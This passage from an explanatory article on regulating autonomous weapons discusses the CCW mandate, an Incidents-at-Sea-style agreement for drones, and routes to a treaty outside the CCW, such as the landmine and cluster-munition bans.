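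The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the press has suggested. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a UN resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty five years later. Removing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate was more serious, because the experts can now fulfil it by writing a list of good practices.

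The Swiss can point to progress since 2023. That year the experts were told to write elements of an instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of the five the Americans wanted. The result is close to a compromise that Wollenmann typed on his phone and showed to other delegates on the first evening, under which states would open negotiations and settle the legal status later. But the mandate does not stop any army from deploying any weapon before the end of 2028, or afterwards if one member objects.

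The CCW's record gives little reason for optimism. The Guardian reported that it had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That claim leaves out a 2003 protocol, but the protocol deals mostly with clearing unexploded shells after a war.

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not fixed by law, which is a good argument for binding rules. American officials who prefer voluntary guidelines are therefore proposing the kind of limit that their own department can most easily set aside.

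### An agreement on incidents

A smaller agreement might suit the rivals better. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and avoid pointing guns or missiles at each other's ships. Naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong, usually without publicity, and by most accounts dangerous encounters became less common.

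In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems. It might require uncrewed boats and aircraft to identify themselves as uncrewed, keep a set distance from other countries' crewed vessels, and never aim a targeting radar at them in peacetime. Each side could also name an officer for the other to call when a drone behaved strangely, so that a government could admit to a malfunction before anyone fired.

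Such rules avoid the hardest part of verification because they govern what a drone does, which the other side can see. If a drone boat comes within 200 metres of a destroyer when the limit is 500, the destroyer's radar will record it. Nobody has to find out whether a person or a program was steering. The owner is responsible either way, so it has a reason to test the software.

Recent experience with China is less encouraging. The United States and China agreed on rules for air and sea encounters in 2014 and 2015. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the whole decade before. China objects to American patrols near its coast and may worry that rules for safe encounters would make the patrols easier. The Soviet navy had less reason for this worry because it shadowed American ships as much as they shadowed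 it. Crisis phone lines also depend on both sides being willing to use them, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Cheap drones could change China's calculation, because if both navies send hundreds of them into the same waters, China will have as many malfunctions to explain as the United States. An incidents agreement could make an accidental war less likely, though it would do little once a war had started. Governments could agree to it without settling what counts as an autonomous weapon.

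### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a ban can negotiate one without Russia's consent. When CCW members could agree only on weak landmine rules in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and 14 months later 122 countries signed a complete ban. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions that took 15 months. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, cited those 15 months in Geneva to dismiss the American proposal for five years of talks.

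The UN General Assembly offers another way round a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Five days later the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. If most of the 163 countries that voted for talks in October also wanted a binding treaty, they could adopt one the same way.

The main builders of AI weapons could stay out of a treaty limiting them, as the United States, Russia and China did with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty signed by Austria and Panama but not by the United States or Russia would leave most of the world's autonomous weapons unrestricted. By contrast, the countries with the most warheads negotiated the limits on nuclear weapons and expected to gain from them.

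A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could influence even countries that refused to sign it. The United States never joined the treaty banning cluster bombs, but the last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, partly because of political pressure and falling orders. A ban on these autonomous weapons might similarly discourage investors and make Washington's allies reluctant to host them. Supporters could also write clearer rules than they would get in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because they would not need Russia's agreement.

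But this influence has been weakest when countries felt threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and landmines in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty. They had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely, and would probably be among the first to want an exemption for drones.
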